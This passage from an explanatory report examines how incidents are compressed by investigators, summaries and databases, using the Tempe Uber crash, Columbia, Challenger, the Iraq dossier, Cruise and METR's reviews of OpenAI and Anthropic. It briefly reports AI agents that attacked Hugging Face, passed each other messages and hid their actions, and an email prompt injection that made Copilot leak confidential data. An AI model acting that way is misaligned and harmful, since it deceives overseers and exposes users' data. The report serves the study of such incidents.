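This approach works only if public reactions reflect the incident itself. If wording changes whom people blame, their reactions partly reflect the headline. Someone who read that Anthropic's models "escaped" might complain about a loss of human control, and an institution using this approach might then try to strengthen oversight of the models while neglecting the network connection. Comparing complaints from people who read different accounts would help show how much the wording influenced them.

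Naming the responsible company may not be enough to make it respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that accountability was no better when the responsible parties could be identified. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or user, mostly deepfakes, seemed to prompt the greatest demand for new laws. Only 48 of the incidents had a recorded response, so these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

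## Why do investigations settle on some causes and fixes?

Journalists often take their account of what caused an accident from an official investigation. The investigators have already compressed the record by deciding which evidence to collect, which causes to pursue and when to stop. A cause they never pursued will be missing from their full report as well as from the headline.

### When to stop asking why

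Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigation could go on indefinitely. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1990 that investigators stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of failure that seems to explain the event, or find something they know how to fix. The last cause they find is therefore not necessarily the most important one.

Investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen also limit their search for causes. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that all eight treated accidents as the end of a chain of causes, though often a complicated one. They argued that investigators who follow a manual find the kinds of causes they were instructed to look for, and then turn each cause into a problem to fix.

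The same researchers then interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from several industries for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those with a practical remedy available. Other stopping rules were more arbitrary. According to safety practitioner Hutchinson's summary of the study, some investigators stopped three steps back from the event, and others when they had about five fixes. Some also found that managers did not welcome criticism. An article in the aviation magazine HindSight similarly lists, among investigators' blind spots, recommendations that are uncomfortable for relationships or the organisation.

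Stopping at a fixable cause is often sensible, because a team with limited time can do little about a cause that nobody can change. But when someone counts the causes found in many investigations to learn why accidents happen, the totals will partly show which problems investigators already knew how to fix.

Investigators who take more time and write longer reports do not necessarily find a wider range of causes. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compared three reports on a death in a Swedish hospital. Doctors had moved a heart-surgery patient to another intensive care unit because beds were short, and a nurse later found the patient lifeless. The hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages, the health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18, and the national accident authority took 33 months and wrote 81. All three identified causes close to the death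 in time and place, and described them as departures from normal practice. This is only one case, and Wrigstad and colleagues already favoured a broader view of accidents.

### One death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

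The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

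The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. After that second it still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it not to use emergency braking if that could only make the crash less severe. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

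The NTSB concluded in one sentence that the crash probably happened because Vasquez was distracted by her phone and so failed to monitor the road and the software. The rest of the report gives a different impression.

| Part of the official response | Whom or what it concerns |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the software |
| Contributing factors | Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and safety culture; Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs; Arizona's weak oversight |
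| Six recommendations | Two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies, one to Uber |
| Criminal case | Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment; prosecutors did not charge Uber |

Two of the NTSB's 19 findings are about Vasquez's inattention, and 11 are about Uber's technology, management or later changes. None of the recommendations is addressed to drivers, although a reader who saw only the probable cause would expect a fix aimed at them. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, calls the conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB had accepted that people are poor at monitoring automated systems.

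The NTSB had a reason to single out Vasquez. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB also says it does not assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" as a ranking of blame. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), an Associated Press story in LAist, reported that Vasquez's inattention was "the main cause", although it also listed most of the contributing factors.

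A prosecutor dropped Uber from the criminal investigation eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on the company's safety culture. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no further explanation. She also asked the police for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. The NTSB's report might not have changed Polk's decision, since a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime.

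Prosecutors in Maricopa County later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. LAist reported that a prosecutor told the judge at the hearing that "the defendant had one job and one job only." The NTSB lists several jobs, including watching the road and noting unusual events on a tablet, which sometimes meant looking away. A second person in the car had shared the work until Uber removed that position about five months before the crash. The tablet work does not explain Vasquez's last glance down, because the tablet's data show that nobody was using it just before the crash. The NTSB found that Vasquez was streaming a television show. Defence lawyers said the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while Vasquez looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

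### The view from the driver's seat

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that investigators should try to work out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Knowing the outcome makes this harder, as the hindsight experiments would suggest, and Dekker describes three ways this happens.

Investigators may collect scattered remarks that fit one explanation. After an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the official report attributed the crew's errors partly to their hurry to land. Its evidence included a four-second exchange about changing runways and a request, about ten minutes earlier, to keep the speed up. Dekker objects that the remarks cited for this explanation were spread over more than half an hour of flying, and that each may have had its own reason.

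Investigators may also point out what people could have done differently. That can help them find new safeguards, but it does not explain what people actually did. Finally, they may compare people's actions with rules or warning signs that seem important only afterwards. The Cali crew's instruments could have shown that the plane was turning the wrong way, but people busy with other tasks can miss information that is available to them.

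The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but this doesn't explain why Vasquez was inattentive. The car had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash with Vasquez on board, according to a statement by the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, which helps explain the inattention. The NTSB calls this kind of inattention "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Better automation can make the problem worse, because the operator gets fewer reminders that the system can fail.

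This kind of explanation does not excuse the conduct. Landsberg wrote that Vasquez knew the rules prohibited phone use while the car was moving, and counted 23 glances at the phone in the last three minutes.

Investigators should try to understand the point of view of Uber's managers as well as the driver's. The managers removed the second operator after the tablet had made recording events easier, and they switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Both decisions probably looked more reasonable before the crash. An investigator who considers the driver's point of view but judges the managers by the result is still showing hindsight bias.

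### Two methods applied to the same crash

Root cause analysis is a family of methods that work backwards from an event, often by repeatedly asking why. A short version for Tempe might go like this:

1. Why did the car hit Herzberg? Vasquez did not brake.
2. Why not? Vasquez was looking at a phone.
3. Why? Vasquez was ignoring the company's ban on phones.

The obvious fix is to retrain operators and enforce the ban. If the first answer had been "the software did not brake", the same method would have led to Uber's fear of false alarms and a different fix. A careful team would follow both branches and trace the causes further back, so root cause analysis does not have to end with the operator. But the method has no rule for which branches to follow or how far.

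Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) contrasts models that treat accidents as chains of events with an approach that treats safety as a problem of control. CAST investigators start by identifying the danger and the limits that should have contained it. They then map the people, organisations and software responsible for enforcing those limits, including the instructions each gives and the feedback each receives. For each part, they ask what it was supposed to do, what it did, and why that seemed right. They also look for problems that affect several parts, such as poor communication or gradual changes in how the system works.

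*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares three such methods, including the accident model behind CAST, by using them to analyse a train derailment at Grayrigg in England. The table below is a simplified CAST analysis of Tempe, based on the NTSB's facts, though the third column is partly inference.

| Who or what had control | What went wrong | Why it may have seemed acceptable | Change made or recommended |
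|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Looked away from the road | 73 earlier trips without a crash | Cameras that alert inattentive operators |
| Driving software | Misclassified Herzberg and held back its brakes | Designers wanted to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator | Keep track of earlier positions and brake even to soften a crash |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and rarely reviewed videos of operators | The tablet simplified the work | Restore the second operator and create a safety department |
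| Arizona | Did not review the safety of Uber's tests | State rules did not require a review | Require an application with a safety plan |
| Federal regulator | Made safety reports voluntary | It wanted to avoid holding back innovation | Make the reports compulsory and evaluate them |

The rows are most useful when read together. The designers relied on an attentive human to handle the situations the software could not. Uber's cameras could have shown whether its operators were attentive, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The short root cause analysis treats Vasquez's distraction as a broken rule, while CAST also treats it as something the company could have discovered before anyone died.

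CAST has drawbacks too. It takes longer, requires access to managers and regulators, and produces more recommendations, which then compete for money and attention. It also needs its own stopping rule, because an analyst could keep tracing causes from the federal regulator to Congress and then to voters. Finding more causes does not prove that the resulting fixes will prevent more accidents.

### Can responsibility be spread too thin?

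Critics of systems accounts worry that if everyone contributed to an accident, nobody will have to answer for it. The operator can blame the managers, the managers can blame the software, and the company can blame the regulator. A phrase such as "inadequate safety culture" makes this easier because it doesn't identify a decision or the person who made it.

The worry is justified when an account is vague, but a broad account can be specific. "Uber removed the second operator about five months before the crash and rarely checked its videos" describes decisions that a regulator, court or board can ask someone to defend. CAST may even make responsibility clearer, because investigators must state what each person or organisation was supposed to do.

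It also helps to separate learning from punishment. US law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This probably makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but it leaves accountability to other institutions. If those institutions pursue only the person nearest to the accident, an account of the systemic causes will not correct the imbalance by itself. In Tempe, Vasquez was convicted of a crime, while the organisations received recommendations.

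A systems account can still hold individuals responsible. Landsberg criticised Uber and the federal regulator at length, but also argued that everyone, including Vasquez and Herzberg, has some responsibility for their own intentional acts.

### Why weak fixes are popular

Hospitals have used root cause analysis for decades, and researchers have counted the fixes that investigators recommend. These researchers usually call a fix, such as retraining, a reminder or a new policy, weak if it depends on people remembering to behave differently. Strong fixes change equipment, buildings or procedures so that the mistake becomes difficult to make or harmless.

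Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They classified 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, found a similar preference at an American academic hospital. Training was the most common type of solution, at 20%, and reinforcing existing policies made up another 15%. Some types of accident kept happening despite repeated analyses.

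These ratings describe the type of fix, not its measured effect, so a good training course might outperform a badly designed machine. A simple model shows why redesign still often has the advantage. Suppose test cars meet n dangerous situations that their software cannot handle. If the operator fails to react with probability d, and a backup braking system then prevents a crash with probability b, the expected number of crashes is

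n × d × (1 − b).

The figures below are invented, with n set at 1,000.

| Fix | Operator fails | Backup works | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 300 |
| Retraining that halves failures | 15% | 0% | 150 |
| Backup braking | 30% | 80% | 60 |
| Backup braking, but operators relax | 50% | 80% | 100 |

Retraining would have to cut operators' failures by four-fifths to match the backup in the third row. The last row shows that a strong fix can lose some of its benefit if people start to rely on it.

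Weak fixes remain attractive because they are cheap, quick and usually within the investigating team's power. They also follow from an explanation that ends with someone's mistake. After the Tempe crash, Uber expanded its operators' training, but it also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Volvo's simulations suggest that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The city also made a strong fix by replacing a decorative brick path on the median with rocks that are hard to walk on. The path had looked like a walkway leading to the road.

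### How to avoid stopping early with an AI agent

When an AI agent causes harm, an investigation can easily stop at the agent's own mistake. Ezell and colleagues call such mistakes cognitive errors and divide them into failures to observe, understand, decide and act. They use the term only to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. These errors come last in the causal chain, after contextual and system factors. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the available information. System factors include training data, training methods, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.

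For the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an investigator could use these categories to keep asking questions.

| Level | Example from the incident | Question to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive error | Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would reject their answers | What led them to believe this? |
| Contextual factor | Many exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way | Why did the agents have no acceptable way to give up? |
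| System factor | Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training | Did training reward this behaviour? |
| Management, added here | Staff let a test continue after the June 27 alert | Who knew about the alert, and who could have stopped the test? |

The last row was added because the framework has no separate category for managers' decisions. Ezell and colleagues mention an aviation system that covers supervision and organisational influences, and they say that their own list is incomplete. An investigator who treated it as complete could repeat the problem that Lundberg and colleagues found in the manuals. In Tempe, such an investigator might have examined the software thoroughly and overlooked the removal of the second operator.

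Missing information can also end an investigation early. In 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Better detection might fix the first failure, but the second might require changing how the model responds to what it detects. Investigators would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and details of Microsoft's defences to tell which failure occurred.

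The records needed to investigate an AI incident may not exist for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of any storage. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer when an incident needs further investigation. Developers should also record the exact model version, its settings and the state of its tools, so that investigators can reconstruct the event.

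With that material, investigators of AI agents can rerun the incident under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This was impossible in Tempe. When investigators cannot run the test, they should say whether they lacked evidence, time or permission, so that readers don't mistake an unexamined cause for one that was ruled out.

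## What goes missing between those who know and those who decide?

Sometimes people in an organisation know about a danger, but those in charge make a decision without that knowledge. The information may be lost when one busy person briefs another, or someone with an interest in the decision may choose what to pass on. Several of the best-documented cases come from outside AI, because official inquiries could compare what the experts knew with what the decision-makers were told.

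### The last line of a Columbia slide

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage using a computer model called Crater and presented their results on slides. NASA's managers decided that the strike did not threaten the flight. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

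One slide, about the heat-resistant tiles, was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The engineers meant that the Crater model had predicted deeper damage than tests had produced, so it seemed cautious. But the last line, a minor sub-point, gave the size of the foam. The tests had used pieces of 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit Columbia was an estimated 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. A manager who read only the title would have thought the model cautious, and would have needed the last line to work out that nobody had tested it on anything like this strike.

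Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of information, obtained three of the engineers' briefings and found important results buried in subheadings, according to *The Columbia Evidence*. He also noticed that one slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a measurable effect in a test to damage that could kill the crew.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited this analysis in its report. The web page *PowerPoint* reproduces a passage in which the board wrote that "key explanations and supporting information are filtered out" as information moves up a hierarchy. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. During the investigation, NASA officials repeatedly gave the board similar slides instead of technical reports. Tufte (2003) welcomed the board's criticism in *Columbia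 Accident Investigation Board*, writing that "serious analysis requires serious tools". Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* reports that a second group, which reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again, also preferred technical reports to slides.

Neither group tested whether managers who read a technical report would have decided differently. An essay in Design Observer (2003) argued that the slides probably did not contribute much to the accident. Tufte had also said that PowerPoint did not bring Columbia down, though it broke the engineers' argument "into tiny fragments".

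Other evidence from the board's investigation supports the sceptics. The manager who told the mission's leaders the results did so aloud, and mentioned that the analysis was unfinished and very uncertain, but then said that nobody had yet seen a danger to the flight. The discussion moved on to repairs after landing. The leaders heard the caveat, but the conclusion that followed made it easy to ignore. Managers had also turned down engineers' requests for photographs of the wing. The foam had broken the wing's leading edge, which has no tiles, so even a clear slide about tiles would have left out the fatal damage. It would have helped mainly by showing managers how little they knew and why they needed the photographs.

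### The engineers' charts for Challenger

Tufte had earlier criticised the charts that engineers used to argue against launching the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

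In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Tufte argued that the Challenger engineers had reached the right conclusion but had not displayed the evidence for it. None of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier launches. The engineers discussed hot gas leaking past the O-ring seals on two launches, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included launches without damage, and found that O-rings had shown damage on all four launches at 63°F or below but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. Tufte graphed this pattern and marked the forecast for Challenger's launch, below 30°F, far to the left of every earlier launch.

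Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte's graph was itself misleading. It showed seal temperatures for earlier launches but the air temperature for Challenger. Tufte's damage score also combined worn seals with leaks of hot gas, though the engineers considered the leaks the real danger. The engineers did not have all the temperatures that Tufte plotted, so they could not have drawn the graph that evening. Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, so he had both first-hand knowledge and a personal stake.

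The reply weakens Tufte's criticism of the engineers, but the commission's figures still show how much the missing launches mattered. Better charts might have helped the engineers persuade the managers they spoke to, but could not have helped the more senior NASA officials who approved the launch, because nobody told those officials about the engineers' objections. The commission criticised this failure separately. A one-sentence summary, such as "the engineers who know these seals advise against launching", would have given those officials the most important fact.

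### Iraq and the missing warnings

In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, about six months before it joined the invasion. The dossier drew on secret assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of these weapons. A committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, then compared the original intelligence, the assessments and the dossier.

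In March 2002, the Joint Intelligence Committee described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". The Butler Review (2004) found that the government's dossier had not made such warnings clear enough, and called this a serious weakness. Readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was, and Tony Blair, the prime minister, strengthened that impression by telling Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The review concluded that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. The dossier could therefore mislead readers about how much evidence supported it even if each judgment was defensible.

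The best-known claim in the dossier was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Intelligence officials believed this referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the JIC left this out of its secret assessment and the government left it out of the dossier. The *Sun* newspaper then ran the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom", about British troops and tourists in Cyprus, which battlefield weapons could not have reached. The Butler Review said the JIC should not have used the claim in either document without explaining what it was thought to mean. It also noted later doubts about the source.

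The JIC's assessments were largely wrong about the weapons. Restoring the caveats would not have corrected them, but it would have shown members of Parliament how easily the assessments could be wrong. The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion in the assessments. In its view, however, the government put the JIC under strain by using the dossier to argue for a policy, because the JIC's job was to assess evidence neutrally.

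### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran the pedestrian over. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

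Cruise staff met several regulators and city officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the meetings. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that did end there. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, described the collision but not the dragging.

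The omission affected what officials would think needed fixing. Someone who knew only about the first impact would see an accident that a human driver had started and the robotaxi had tried to avoid. The dragging revealed a fault in Cruise's software, which had misclassified the impact as a side collision and so pulled the car over. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to correct the software's response to collisions.

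By then, the state had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise's chief executive resigned. In 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports. Cruise also paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing its cost and growing competition.

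Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission mainly to poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that employees had planned to deceive regulators. The firm was working for Cruise, so its explanation warrants some caution. Whatever the cause, playing the full video was not an adequate substitute for a summary. A twenty-second description of the dragging would have told officials what to look for and led them to ask for the video again when the connection failed.

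### Why readers don't correct for one-sided evidence

Readers could protect themselves from writers with a stake in the decision by discounting what they read. *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people do this. Participants read the background to legal disputes and predicted how a jury would decide. Some also read arguments from one side's lawyer, while others read arguments from both. Those who read one side's arguments knew they were missing the other side's case, and they could have worked out much of it from the background.

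Participants who had heard only one side still favoured it in their predictions. They were more confident but less accurate than participants who had heard both sides. Asking people to consider the strength of the other side's arguments reduced the bias but did not remove it. The extra confidence makes sense under the story model of jurors' decisions, since one lawyer's arguments fit together more easily than two opposing sets.

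A calculation can separate the effect of one-sided selection from the effect of brevity. Suppose an incident has two possible causes, A and B, which are equally likely at first. Investigators make six independent findings. Three of them each double the odds of A, and the other three each double the odds of B. On the full record, the odds of A are

2³ × (1/2)³ = 1,

which means even odds. A company that prefers cause A publishes a summary with only the three findings that support it. The odds now seem to be 2³, or 8 to 1, and a reader who takes the summary at face value will be about 89% sure of A. Every finding in the summary is true.

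Brevity alone would rarely have this effect. There are 20 ways to choose three findings from six, and only two of them include findings for just one cause. A writer who picked at random would therefore leave the reader with odds of 8 to 1, in one direction or the other, only 10% of the time, and odds of 2 to 1 otherwise. The company's summary is no shorter than a random one, but it always gives odds of 8 to 1 for the cause the company prefers.

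A suspicious reader could correct for this if they knew the total number of findings, n. If the company publishes every finding that favours A, the n − 3 missing ones must all favour B, so the odds of A are 2⁶⁻ⁿ to 1.

| Findings in the full record | Findings in the summary, all for A | Odds of A after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 to 1 |
| 6 | 3 | Even |
| 8 | 3 | 1 to 4 |

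In practice, findings differ in strength, and readers seldom know how many there are. Still, a writer who states how much evidence is missing, and why, helps readers adjust for the gap. The regulators who met Cruise could not do this because they had no sign that anything was missing.

### Redactions and scope limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own incidents. In 2026, METR investigated OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements that gave it access to confidential material but let the companies withhold some of it from publication.

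For the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with Wijk and colleagues. Six of them, such as which models took part and whether they hid their actions, resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded three other topics METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training.

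These limits affected which causes the investigators could examine. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents took assignments from each other. Wijk and colleagues reported the remark but could not investigate it, though they could examine the impossible exercises in detail. Partly because of the agreement, then, a reader of their findings may give more weight to the exercises than to the training. The answer about the exercises was still useful, and this does not mean that OpenAI chose the questions to produce that effect.

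OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues marked this redaction in the text, put paraphrased reasoning in special brackets, and wrote that they had noted any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They also disclosed two less visible influences. OpenAI had commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, which led them to make some changes, and it had given METR about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

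Readers could also easily miss that Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's own report in advance and did not check its claims. Comparing the two reports was still useful. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents were told to use only the intended weakness and would fail if they used another method. Forlini also gave the period covered as only July 7 to 13. Nearly all the transcripts came from those days, but the agreed period began on June 26.

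METR's reviews at Anthropic dealt with risk and the pace of research rather than a single incident. Their terms and the amount of missing evidence varied widely.

| METR's work | Evidence available to METR | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers | Redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Most verbatim reasoning and some details of the main model |
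| Review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, November | A private version of the company's risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the greatest power over this review but removed nothing from it. However, the reviewers relied on a single document written by the company, so the absence of removals doesn't make this review the most complete of the three.

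A statement about redactions can also leave out evidence that a company never included in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers an earlier Anthropic report, from February. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the full material.

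The November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had the largest gap between what the evaluators knew and what readers could see. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. They included a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and readers could not check whether the evaluators' interpretation was right.

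Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given broader reasons, saying that some safety information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The company's solution was to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. This has some clear advantages over letting the company both choose the evidence and draw the conclusions. METR had seen both the published and the redacted material, and its main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, was not reassuring.

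Outside access also showed that Anthropic's public risk report in August, like the dossier on Iraq, kept a defensible judgment but left out much of the uncertainty around it. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

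In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A legislator who read only "not yet" would probably have thought there was more time to act.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on the pace of research. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

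The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Confidential access would address the worry about competitors as long as nobody leaked the material, and it would let the committee question METR's interpretation. The public would still have to trust the committee's account of the material.

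## What do incident counts and famous cases do to policy?

A legislator who cannot see the record of an AI incident can still look up how many incidents a public database lists, or remember a famous case. The count leaves out the circumstances of each incident, and a single case doesn't show how often similar incidents happen. Most counts come from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

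### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and most people send news articles. A human editor then decides whether the report describes a new event or one already in the database. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to describe each event in about 500 characters, covering what happened, how AI was involved and whom it harmed. Editors should write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where the sources have not established a fact. They should rewrite the description only if new information changes the essentials, though they can add later developments in a note. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors about hindsight bias when a recall or verdict comes later.

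AIAAIC also reviews submissions from anyone, but its scope is wider because it accepts controversies. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined six of its entries and thought three might not be incidents under some definitions. One was about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. They picked the six by filtering for worldwide events in 2024, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such entries are.

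The OECD's incident monitor is almost entirely automated. Ledford (2025) explains in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that in 2024 the monitor took each incident's headline and summary from the article whose publisher had the most web traffic. Policymakers therefore saw the most visited publisher's version of an incident first.

The OECD changed this method in November 2024. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the current process has four main steps:

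1. A commercial news service groups articles about the same event and tags those that concern AI.
2. Two OpenAI models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and then check the individual articles.
3. A third OpenAI model writes the title and summary from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rank in their own countries. It also assigns the type of harm, its severity and the people affected.
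4. The same model decides whether the event belongs with an earlier entry.

Using three articles makes the summary less dependent on a single newspaper, but prominent outlets still have the most influence. The timing may matter more, because the software writes the summary when it adds the event and collects further articles for only four days. This helps explain why the entry on the Hugging Face attack still refers to one agent. The OECD also warns that the software is likely to treat articles published after the four days as a separate event, so coverage of a long investigation can add to the count without any new incident.

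### What the totals measure

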